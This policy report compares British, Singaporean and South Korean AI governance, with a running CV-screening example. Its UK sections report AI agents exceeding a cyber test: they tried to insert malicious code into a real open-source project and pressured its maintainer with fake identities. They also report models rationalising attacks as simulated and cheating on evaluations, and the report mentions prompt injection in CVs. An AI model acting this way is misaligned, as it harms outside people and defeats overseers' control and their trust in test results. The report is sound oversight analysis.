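An open-weight model can do as much damage as a closed one of the same ability, and its developer cannot supervise how people use it. The gap in ability between open and closed models therefore matters. The Trends Report put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. In July 2026 the institute published its own measurement for cyber capabilities, in which two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

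When a test of a closed model reveals a dangerous ability, governments may therefore have about half a year's warning before anyone can download a model with the same ability. The estimate comes from a few models and one kind of task, so it would be unwise to count on the full period.

#### The December 2026 cyber range

In April 2026 a model became the first to complete the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder test environments with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

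The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11 before an unrelated technical fault stopped its last run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the fastest success at 5 hours and 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the NCSC responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now.

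Twelve successes in a row do not prove that the model always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would get the same result about one time in twenty. But even 78% would be alarming, and GPT-5.6 Sol's failure suggests that the range was hard and that the newer models are much better at this.

### What the results can support

The Zero Energy runs took place with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. This is the right way to find out what a model is capable of, since a criminal might get past the safeguards or steal the weights, but it is a poor way to estimate what an ordinary customer could do with the public version. Thesis9 also notes that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore evidence of capability under favourable conditions. To estimate the danger to a real company, an authority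 would also need to test with the safeguards on and defenders at work.

Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when its reasoning treats the situation as a test. It might behave unusually well because someone may be watching, or unusually badly because nothing seems to be at stake. Hiding the test can also be hard. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in a sandbox with measures to conceal where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name.

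In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in simulations with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model often reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that invents reasons to call its targets fictional could do the same in ordinary use.

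Scores can also be too high. In July 2026 the institute reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations. If a model finds the answer without doing the task, the score overstates its skill, so someone has to read the transcripts as well as count the successes.

A test result is also more useful when someone can act on it. If a test finds a fault in a closed model after release, the developer can add a safeguard or switch the model off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Developers sometimes try to make open-weight models safer by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. The institute tested this method on biological models in October 2026 and found it effective, though possibly not against someone who trains the model further. For open-weight models, the most important tests are therefore those done before release,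 which again need the developer's consent.

### When the institute lost control of a test

On 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. AI agents that were supposed to be solving a cybersecurity exercise had started to act against real people and organisations on the internet. The institute contained the activity within about an hour of discovering it and published its *Incident Report* a week later.

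In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The attempt failed. According to the institute's technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the activity took place from 25 to 28 July and, to the best of the institute's knowledge, did no real-world harm.

The institute had run the exercise 122 times with several models, and agents went beyond their task in 10 of those runs. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of the ten runs were among the 43 that used Mythos 5. That is 21%, compared with about 1% of the other 79 runs. The comparison is imperfect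 because one agent left material online that other agents found and used, so the runs may not have been independent.

The institute's test setup was much of the cause. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, which was its routine practice at the time. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. The exercise was nearly impossible, which may have pushed persistent agents towards unusual methods. Nobody was watching the runs live, which is probably why activity that began on 25 July went unnoticed until 28 July.

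The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes made with the NCSC's help. Staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute monitors tests in real time so that it can block actions outside the task. Test designers must assume that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions. By 1 October the institute could resume most of its testing.

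The institute deserves credit for disclosing the incident quickly and in detail. But it investigated its own conduct, and the main second opinion came from Anthropic, whose model took most of the actions. An authority that tests dangerous models should have somebody outside the testing team approve the riskiest experiments and investigate failures. An event like this would probably be reportable in Malaysia, whose proposed definition of an AI incident includes near misses, but if the Central AI Authority had run the test, it would be reporting to itself.

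### Depending on consent

The institute depends on companies for access to unreleased models, and most of the important companies are American. On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure first. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model.

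The White House then changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again give the institute early access. The interruption probably lasted longer than the 17 days between the two newspaper reports, since Anthropic had begun to withhold models before the first. By 1 December the institute was publishing its results for GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least OpenAI was cooperating.

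The American position has some logic, because a model that can break into networks could expose weaknesses in government systems, and a country would want to repair its own before others learn of them. The harm to Britain also depends on the length of the delay. A week might matter little, but if the American review finished on the day of release, British tests could no longer influence it.

The United States had set up its own testing scheme only weeks earlier. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to test whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks, and the White House had completed the framework by early August. Stanciuc (2026) stresses in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that companies can decline to take part.

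Both governments rely on voluntary testing, but the US government has far more influence over American companies. Stan notes that earlier in 2026 it had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. After that, a company would hesitate to refuse a request from the White House. The British government can offer the institute's expertise and access to a smaller market.

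### The Commons committee's ten gaps

British politicians were already questioning the voluntary system. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In the letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient and what rules required companies to report such incidents.

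In October another committee of MPs, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to current representatives of the companies. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), was published on 18 November. It calls the institute's work "invaluable" but identifies ten gaps in the British framework.

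| Gap | What it means in practice |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Nobody has settled how dangerous is too dangerous |
| No statutory power over access to models | A company can refuse the institute |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A company can vouch for its own model |
| Weak controls on internal use, training and containment | A model can cause harm before anyone sells it |
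| No safety evidence required before release | A company can release first and test later |
| No mandatory incident reporting | The government may learn of an escape from the news |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A bad test result has no legal effect |
| Weak safeguards for irreversible release | A developer can publish weights that nobody can recall |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Injured people may struggle to get compensation |
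| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Employees who give warning may risk their careers |

EU law already fills several of these gaps for the most advanced models, although its reach over internal testing is disputed.

The committee does not think any single law would be enough, so it suggests combining targeted legislation with a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, new digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. The government is pursuing its own international agreement, the proposed Manchester Compact.

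### Whether testing should be compulsory

The committee argues that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access to models before release nor disclosure of incidents, and that a company has no obligation to act when the government's assessment is worse than its own. The events of September support the committee's point about access. Voluntary testing also has a selection problem, because companies with careless safety teams or embarrassing models have the most reason to decline it.

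There are good reasons to keep the institute itself out of regulation, however. Engineers may show more to a tester who cannot punish them. Researchers willing to join a laboratory may not want to join an enforcement agency, and the institute already has to recruit them on lower pay. A regulator must also give notice, hear objections and defend its decisions in court, which would slow work that has to keep pace with new models every few weeks. Under the voluntary system, the institute had already tested more than 30 systems by the end of 2025.

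Jurisdiction is also a problem because, as the committee itself notes, most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law. A statutory right of access would not have settled the September dispute, because Anthropic would have faced a British demand and an American request to refuse it, and might well have delayed its British release. Parliament can require a test before a model is sold in Britain, but a company will comply only if it wants British customers more than it minds the test. The requirement would not affect open weights published abroad.

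Most of these objections apply to making the institute a regulator, and are weaker against giving powers to another body. A separate regulator could require access and incident reports, while the institute ran the tests and passed on any serious finding. Companies might still be less candid than they are now, knowing that a bad result could reach the regulator. That risk seems acceptable in return for access that a company cannot withdraw. The regulator could start by requiring incident reports, which cost companies little and do not depend on having enough testers.

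Malaysia would have less to bargain with than Britain. Its planned institute has no record of testing advanced models and no established relationships with their developers, so a legal right to test would probably achieve little at first. The institute could begin with open-weight models, which it can test without permission, and with products such as the screening tool, whose vendors it can usually reach.

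## Singapore's voluntary governance frameworks and testing tools

Singapore has no general AI law. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, publishes voluntary frameworks for companies, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, offers tools for testing AI products. Singapore also has an AI Safety Institute, a counterpart to Britain's. The institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a joint test that it co-led. IMDA's frameworks and tools are more useful for finished products such as the CV-screening tool.

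### How the guidance grew

IMDA also serves as the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), and it issued its first AI guidance under that name. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2019) grew out of a June 2018 discussion paper. Governments and international bodies were publishing lists of ethical principles at the time, and PDPC wanted to turn such principles into steps companies could follow.

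PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020) is the second edition, published a year after the first. It covers internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, the management of data and models, and communication with the people affected. PDPC drew on companies' experience and on discussions in expert groups at the European Commission and the OECD, and added advice on making systems robust and auditable, along with examples from companies. Mastercard, for instance, gives each proposed use of AI a risk score. High-risk projects go to a council that includes the heads of data, privacy and information security, while low-risk ones skip this review. PDPC's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework*, a self-assessment guide written with the World Economic Forum, helps companies compare their practices with the framework.

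IMDA, the AI Verify Foundation and the company Aicadium then wrote a discussion paper on the risks of generative AI, which led to the Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024). Its nine parts include incident reporting, third-party testing and ways to show that AI produced a text or picture. The 2020 edition was mainly for companies that deploy AI, but the 2024 framework also includes advice for model developers, such as the foreign company in the CV example.

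In January 2026 IMDA published a framework for AI agents. An agent can update a customer database or make a payment, so a mistake can do damage before anyone has read its output. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the digital ministry, also mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before. IMDA released version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May. It incorporated feedback from more than 60 companies, according to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026).

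IMDA consulted companies and government agencies before the January launch, then asked for comments and case studies. The law firm Bird & Bird (2026) told its clients that IMDA would acknowledge contributors in later versions, an incentive that is easy to offer and probably effective. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* mentions that the head of the firm's technology practice contributed some of the additions. This process should keep the advice practical, but companies that sell or use AI have far more reason to take part than job applicants whose CVs it screens.

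IMDA has added to its guidance without replacing the earlier parts. The agent framework still builds on the 2020 edition, whose foreword cites the text generator GPT-2 as an example of recent progress. This gives companies a stable base, but a vendor that turned the screening tool into an agent would now have to read three frameworks.

### How closely a person should supervise a decision

The 2020 framework uses risk to decide how much human oversight a decision needs. PDPC distinguishes three approaches.

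| Approach | The person's role | In the CV example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Makes each decision, with AI giving advice | A recruiter decides on every application and sees the score |
| Human-over-the-loop | Monitors the system and can take over | The tool rejects applicants, and a recruiter watches the results and can step in |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | Has no way to override the system | The tool rejects applicants and nobody checks |

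To choose an approach, a company rates the probability and severity of harm each as high or low, which gives a grid of four cells, compared with 25 in the Australian one. PDPC's worked example is an online shop that recommends food products. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer still decides whether to buy, so the shop can leave people out of the loop even if bad recommendations are common. PDPC does not assign an approach to the two high-severity cells, so a company has to use its own judgement there.

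If the screening tool only sets the order in which a recruiter reads every CV, the severity of harm is low, and nobody needs to approve the order. If it rejects applicants by itself and a test has shown that it marks down applicants with career breaks, the severity and probability of harm are both high, so the employer should have a recruiter decide on every application.

PDPC also suggests considering whether a harm is reversible, whether people can seek recourse and whether human involvement is feasible. In hiring, the first two are reasons for close supervision, since rejected applicants seldom learn why and may have nobody to appeal to. Feasibility can be a reason for less supervision. For example, an employer with 10,000 applications might say that its recruiters cannot read them all, and have them check only a sample of the rejections.

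Even reading every CV might not reveal the fault. PDPC notes that some risks appear only at group level, and gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm that leads many investors to make the same trade. In hiring, a recruiter may find one low score for a returning parent plausible. The pattern shows only when someone compares hundreds of scores, so the employer needs statistics as well as a person in the loop.

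PDPC did not intend the framework for companies that install updated off-the-shelf software that now includes AI. If an update added a ranking feature to the employer's old recruitment software, the employer could reasonably conclude that the framework was not meant for it, even though applicants would face the same risk as if the employer had bought a new tool.

### The framework for AI agents

The vendor might later turn the tool into an agent that reads CVs, writes to candidates, books interviews and sends rejections. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) lists hiring decisions as an example of biased or unfair actions by agents. Its advice has four parts.

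#### Limiting risk in advance

IMDA assesses risk by likelihood and impact, as most frameworks do, but it lists factors specific to agents. Impact depends partly on whether the agent can see sensitive data, whether it can change data or only read it, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The likelihood of harm rises with the complexity of the task, the agent's freedom to plan its own work and its exposure to outside systems.

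Several of these factors make the hiring agent risky. It reads personal data and sends emails that can't be unsent. It also opens documents written by strangers, so an applicant could hide an instruction to the agent in a CV, an attack known as prompt injection.

IMDA recommends that the employer reduce these risks through design, by giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, making it follow a set procedure where possible, and having a way to take it offline. Each agent should also have its own identity, so that the records show which agent acted and on whose behalf. A user should not be able to give an agent more authority than the user has. For example, a recruiter without access to payroll data could not grant that access to the hiring agent.

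Some risk will remain after these measures, and IMDA leaves each company to decide how much is tolerable. A binding scheme would need someone outside the company to set or check that limit, at least for serious harms.

#### Keeping people accountable

The employer remains accountable for what its agent does. IMDA recommends dividing responsibilities clearly among senior managers, product teams, security staff and users. The employer should also check whether its contracts with the vendor and other suppliers cover matters such as security, performance and data protection. If the contracts leave gaps, it should reconsider whether to use the agent.

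A person should approve high-stakes or irreversible actions, which probably include sending a rejection. The request for approval should be short and clear. In one published example, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, needs permission by default to edit files or run commands, and it explains complex commands in plain English. A suspicious command needs approval even if the user has approved it before.

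The May update also deals with people who approve everything an agent proposes. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA now suggests monitoring how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. A recruiter who approves a hundred rejections in ten minutes spends an average of six seconds on each, which is hardly enough for a proper review. Malaysia could use this monitoring to put its proposed human review requirement into practice.

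Override rates are harder to interpret. A recruiter might never disagree with the agent because its recommendations are excellent, or because the recruiter has stopped reading them. The employer could check which is true by inserting a few recommendations it knows to be wrong.

#### Technical controls

Before deployment, a company should test whether the agent completes the whole task, follows company policy and uses its tools correctly. It should then introduce the agent gradually and keep monitoring it, because tests cannot cover everything an agent might encounter. The update adds advice on choosing controls for each stage of development. It also recommends managing changes carefully, since a small modification can have large effects in a complex system.

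GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, introduced AI coding assistants in phases. In the first phase, only its own employees could use them, on low-risk systems and without external tools. During this phase, GovTech built central logging and monitoring for a wider rollout, tested its safeguards against attacks, and reduced the burden on the people who had to approve the assistants' actions.

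#### Users' responsibilities

Companies should tell users what an agent can do, what data it can access and what the users are responsible for. They should also train staff to supervise the agent. If agents take over entry-level tasks, employees may lose the skills they need when an agent fails. For example, a recruiter who has never screened CVs without help will struggle to judge whether the agent is screening them well. The May update discusses this risk in more detail than the first version.

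One published case study closely resembles the hiring example. The software company Workday uses a Recruiter Agent in its own operations to help screen and evaluate candidates. The interface identifies the agent as AI and shows its reasoning so that users can review the results.

However, an applicant whose CV the agent reads may never interact with it, and so may not count as a user. The 2020 framework's advice on communicating with affected people is more relevant to applicants, but it is voluntary, whereas the EU will make it mandatory to tell them about the tool.

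### A case study: the Dayos ticketing agent

Dayos, a Singapore-based automation company, built an agent to handle internal requests for IT help. The agent either resolves a request or passes it to a person. Dayos assessed each type of request for severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human oversight, then gave the agent one of three levels of freedom in handling it.

| Tier | Type of action | What the agent may do |
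|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low severity and fully reversible, such as a password reset | Act alone, with biweekly audits |
| 2 | Moderate severity and partly reversible | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix, but act only with a person's approval |
| 3 | High severity and hard to reverse, such as changing someone's permissions | Nothing; the agent cannot take the action |

These criteria resemble those in the 2020 framework, but Dayos rates each kind of action separately. A single rating for the whole agent would have been too strict for routine requests or too lax for dangerous ones. The hiring agent could similarly be allowed to book interviews by itself and propose a shortlist for a recruiter to approve, but be given no means of sending a rejection.

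The rating for password resets is questionable. A reset is easy to undo, but an attacker who persuades the agent to reset a colleague's password could get into the account long before the next audit. IMDA recommends threat modelling (working out how someone might attack a system), and Dayos may well have identity checks that the published summary leaves out. But under a voluntary framework, no outside body has to approve the company's tiers. An authority that copied this approach would want to examine a company's ratings as well as confirm that they exist.

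### The testing tools

AI Verify, IMDA's first testing toolkit, dates from 2022 and combines technical tests with a checklist of good processes. The tests can check, for instance, whether a system's predictions are less accurate for some groups than for others. A company completes the checklist by recording what it has done and keeping the evidence. The toolkit produces a report but does not certify that a system is safe or fair.

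The original toolkit applied only to "traditional" AI, not generative AI, according to *Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes*, a legal article published by the National University of Singapore. In 2024 IMDA added Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing applications built on language models. It combines benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method, and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system behave in unwanted ways.

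The screening tool partly fits both categories because it uses a generative model for the traditional job of scoring. The vendor would want to run the kind of fairness test found in AI Verify and use Moonshot to test the tool with CVs that contain hidden instructions.

#### Mapping AI Verify to other frameworks

A vendor that sells abroad may have to show similar evidence under several frameworks. To reduce this repetition, IMDA has worked on "crosswalks", which match the items in one framework to those in another. It published one with NIST in 2023. A crosswalk from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, includes descriptions from AI Verify's checklist. The items under accountability include clear internal roles and access controls that determine who may see the training data, start a training run or put a model into use.

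If the vendor already keeps these records for AI Verify, a crosswalk shows where it can reuse them, but does not make them legally sufficient. For example, AI Verify is not a harmonised standard in the EU, so using it creates no presumption of compliance there.

#### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

A company that tests its own product with a toolkit can keep the results to itself. In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that brought in outside testers. The Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* says the pilot aimed to identify good practice by testing generative AI applications that organisations had already built.

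They paired 17 organisations that had deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore, and the rest came from eight other places. Some organisations chose their own testers, while the AI Verify Foundation found partners for others. Almost all the applications were already in use, mostly with a person in the loop.

The testers examined whole applications instead of the models underneath. The AI Verify Foundation reasons that the acceptable level of error depends on the use. A clinical application, for example, needs to be more reliable than a customer-service chatbot. An application also connects the model to data, processes and other software, any of which may fail. In the CV example, the foreign company's model could pass every test, but the tool would still treat an applicant unfairly if the vendor's software dropped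 the second page of the CV.

The organisers published the findings on 29 May 2025, less than four months after the launch. One was that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the right tests to interpreting the results. *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness*, an article on the website of Singapore's Economic Development Board, quotes Shameek Kundu of the foundation as saying the technology was "not good enough for us to blindly trust". AI has improved greatly since then, so it can probably do more of the work now.

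The pilot is good evidence that outside testers can examine real products without a law requiring participation. It is much weaker evidence about the average product, because the participants volunteered and were willing to show their products to a tester.

#### The starter kit and the sandbox

IMDA used lessons from the pilot to write a starter kit of voluntary guidelines for testing applications built on language models. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the consultation draft covered four risks: false statements ("hallucination"), undesirable content, data disclosure, and vulnerability to attack. Unfair scoring was not a separate category, so the vendor of a screening tool would probably still have to design its own test with paired CVs. In January 2026 IMDA was also preparing guidelines for testing agents.

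The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, and the AI Verify Foundation publishes case studies from it. The sandbox's main benefit is help with testing. Unlike the European sandboxes, it offers no relief from an AI law, because Singapore does not have one.

### Where the guidance meets the law

A company that adopts a voluntary framework must still follow existing law. PDPC says this in the 2020 edition, and warns that companies must also check the rules of their own sector. It adds that adoption can help a company show that it has responsible practices for handling personal data. If the screening tool leaked applicants' CVs, the employer might be able to cite its adoption of the framework as evidence of such practices, but it would still have to answer for the leak under the data-protection law.

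Unfair rejection is a matter for employment law. Singapore's Parliament passed the Workplace Fairness Act in January 2025. It prohibits discrimination in employment on grounds including sex and caregiving responsibilities, so it could apply to a tool that marks down parents for career breaks. The government did not plan to bring the Act into force until 2027. PDPC deliberately left legal liability out of its framework, which does not specify how the employer, the vendor and the model company should share the cost of a claim.

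#### The financial regulator's guidelines

Banks and insurers face closer supervision. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018, before the first Model Framework. On 7 October 2026 it issued detailed guidelines on AI risk. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* that the guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI.

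Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to make clear who is accountable for AI risks, manage those risks throughout the lifecycle and control the risks of third-party AI. They can do this in proportion to the risk. MAS guidelines are not law, and departing from them is not an offence. But institutions have a strong reason to follow them, because MAS licenses and inspects institutions and can take poor compliance into account when it assesses them.

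MAS also relied heavily on industry. It reviewed the use of AI at key banks in 2024, then consulted on a draft from November 2025 to January 2026. In March 2026 it released a toolkit with practical advice and case studies. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management Published* describes the toolkit as a supplement from industry participants, and Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that 24 firms were involved.

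Institutions seem to have gained time from the consultation. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* reports that the draft proposed a 12-month transition. The final version keeps this period for oversight and risk-management systems, but allows 24 months for lifecycle controls. In the draft, those included fairness, testing, monitoring and change management, the controls most likely to catch a biased hiring tool. Institutions have until 7 October 2028 to put the lifecycle controls in place, ten months after the EU's duties for hiring tools begin.

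If a bank and a supermarket in Singapore bought the same AI tool for screening job applicants, they would face different requirements. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that the MAS guidelines hold institutions accountable for AI in the services they deliver, even if a third party developed or operates it. Recruitment is an internal use, but the guidelines cover AI of every kind, so the bank would presumably have to manage the tool's risks too. The supermarket could ignore all of IMDA's frameworks as long as it obeyed the general law. An applicant's protection from the tool's faults would therefore depend on which employer received the CV.

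#### AI agents in finance

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes a white paper that MAS published with financial and technology companies in July 2026. The white paper proposes safeguards that apply while an agent is carrying out financial tasks. This matters for payments because a review the next morning may come too late to recover the money. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents.

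A new MAS body has also started work on good practice for agents (Tan, 2026, *MAS’ Future of Finance Institute starts operations with AI focus*). Two weeks later, the MAS chairman announced safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI "missions" for finance (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). MAS is thus gaining practical experience before it decides whether agents need additional rules.

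### Speed and the missing figures on compliance

Supporters of voluntary guidance can point to its speed. IMDA revised its agent framework four months after publishing it, while the EU's duties for hiring tools will start more than three years after the AI Act entered into force. A voluntary framework needs no vote in parliament, and a bad recommendation is easy to correct.

Singapore has published its frameworks quickly, but companies may not adopt them as quickly. The 2020 foreword welcomed the "diversity" of organisations using the Model Framework but gave no number. The later figures, for the agent framework, the pilot and the financial toolkit, count only participants. They show that some companies are interested, but not how many follow the advice or whether their products became safer as a result.

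The participants are also unlikely to be typical. Google, PwC, Tencent and Workday contributed case studies on AI agents, and companies of that size can afford specialists in AI governance. A small recruitment agency with a cheap screening tool may need the advice more, but has less time to read it and no duty to report what it does.

Singapore has made a good case that voluntary tools help willing companies, but it has not shown that they change the behaviour of unwilling ones. MAS supervises banks more closely, which suggests that the government does not rely on goodwill alone where a regulator can check on companies.

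IMDA could fill much of this gap without a new law. It could survey a random sample of employers each year and ask some of those that say they follow the frameworks to provide evidence. With the employers' permission, it could also run paired CVs through their screening tools and publish the overall results. If employers that followed the guidance had fairer tools than similar employers that did not, this would be much better evidence than a longer list of participants. Public agencies could also require an AI Verify report from any vendor selling them a hiring tool, which would reach some companies that never volunteer.

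## South Korea's AI Basic Act

Unlike Singapore, South Korea has a general AI law, so the vendor of a CV-screening tool has legal duties there. The AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, a year and a day after its enactment. It provides for a risk framework, a supervising ministry and a safety institute in one statute, much as Malaysia plans to do. However, the government suspended investigations and fines for at least the first year.

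The Ministry of Science and ICT runs most of the system. It both promotes and regulates the AI industry, as Malaysia proposes for its Authority. The Act also applies to companies abroad, according to the law firm Cooley's overview, *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (2026). *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, mentions a duty on foreign AI companies operating in the country to designate a Korean representative. This gives officials someone to question but does not by itself give them access to a model.

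### Three tracks

The Act has separate rules for high-impact AI, for very large models and for generative AI.

| Track | What it covers | Who decides | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems in listed fields that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights | The company, then the ministry if the company asks | Risk management, explanation, user protection, human oversight, records |
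| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP that also meet the minister's criteria | The developer counts the computation; the minister sets the criteria | Managing risks throughout the lifecycle and responding to incidents |
| Generative AI | Products that generate text, images, sound or video | The company, using the ministry's guidelines | Notices to users and labels on output |

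A system can fall under more than one track. If the screening tool also wrote emails to candidates, the vendor would have to consider the rules for generative AI as well as those for high-impact AI.

The Act lists ten fields for high-impact AI, compared with eight in the EU's list. One covers judgements that significantly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments". The others include energy, healthcare, transport, public services and the assessment of school pupils. The government can add a field by presidential decree, whereas the EU would need new legislation, so South Korea could respond more quickly to a new kind of harm.

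The threshold for high-performance AI is ten times the EU's. The 100-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate would need about 11 times as much training computation to reach it. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* explains that under the draft decree, a system above the threshold also had to meet criteria announced by the minister, who would consider the state of the technology and the degree of risk. A dangerous model below the threshold is still exempt from the safety duties. A bill introduced on 3 August 2026 would let the state designate models that seriously threaten national security or public safety, according to 안's *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지* (2026).

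The company can label generative AI output visibly or with a mark that only a machine can read. If it chooses the hidden mark, it must also tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'* (조, 2026) reports complaints that this extra notice makes hidden marks hardly worth using.

### Asking the ministry about the screening tool

The vendor must decide for itself whether the screening tool is high-impact before selling it in South Korea. Lawyer Lee Geun-woo stresses in his column in 정 (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, that Article 33 makes this review compulsory.

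The vendor first checks the list of fields. The tool is used in hiring, so it passes this step whatever the employer's business. Lee's example is a car-parts manufacturer that uses AI to select applicants.

The vendor then considers how much the tool affects the result. The ministry's guideline takes into account how widespread, severe and frequent any harm could be, what a malfunction would lead to, and how much people actually intervene. Software that corrects spelling in CVs would not be high-impact, because it only assists the recruiter. A tool that scores and ranks applicants effectively decides who is rejected, so Lee considers it different even though both are used in hiring.

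Lee doubts that having a recruiter make the final decision helps the vendor if the recruiter simply copies the ranking. An interface with only an approval button could even be evidence that the review was a formality. The EU's approach is similar and creates the same difficulty for the vendor, which may not know how carefully each employer reads the CVs.

A vendor that concludes its tool is not high-impact should record which field it considered and why the effect was not significant. Otherwise it cannot prove it did the review. If it is still unsure, it can ask the ministry through an online form, attaching a description of the product and an outline of the training data. The vendor may have trouble providing the outline because the foreign company trained the underlying model.

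The ministry can consult an expert committee, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry normally has 30 days to answer and can extend this once by another 30, so the vendor should allow two months before launch. A free support desk can advise the vendor sooner but does not make the decision.

Under this procedure, a cautious vendor can get an official answer before it sells anything, unlike an EU provider that claims an exemption. But the vendor has to ask, and one that prefers to stay outside the rules has little reason to. Malaysia could copy the procedure and also let its Authority open a review when applicants complain.

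### What the vendor must do

Article 34 would require the vendor of a high-impact screening tool to draw up and follow a risk management plan. The plan might list unfair scoring of career breaks as a risk and commit the vendor to testing for it after each model update. The vendor must also be able to explain the main criteria behind a result and give an overview of the training data, as far as technically possible.

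The company must have a plan to protect users, people to oversee the system, and records of all this work. Users must be able to find contact details for the person in charge of oversight. According to The Asia Business Daily, the November 2025 draft of the decree also required companies to publish their main measures, apart from trade secrets. Applicants and journalists could then compare vendors' stated measures and learn more than they can from an EU technical file.

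The Act only requires companies to make an effort to assess a high-impact product's effects on fundamental rights before offering it, so a vendor that skips the assessment is unlikely to face a penalty. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* records that an amendment of January 2026 strengthened protection for "AI-vulnerable" groups in these assessments, but the change will help only people affected by companies that carry them out.

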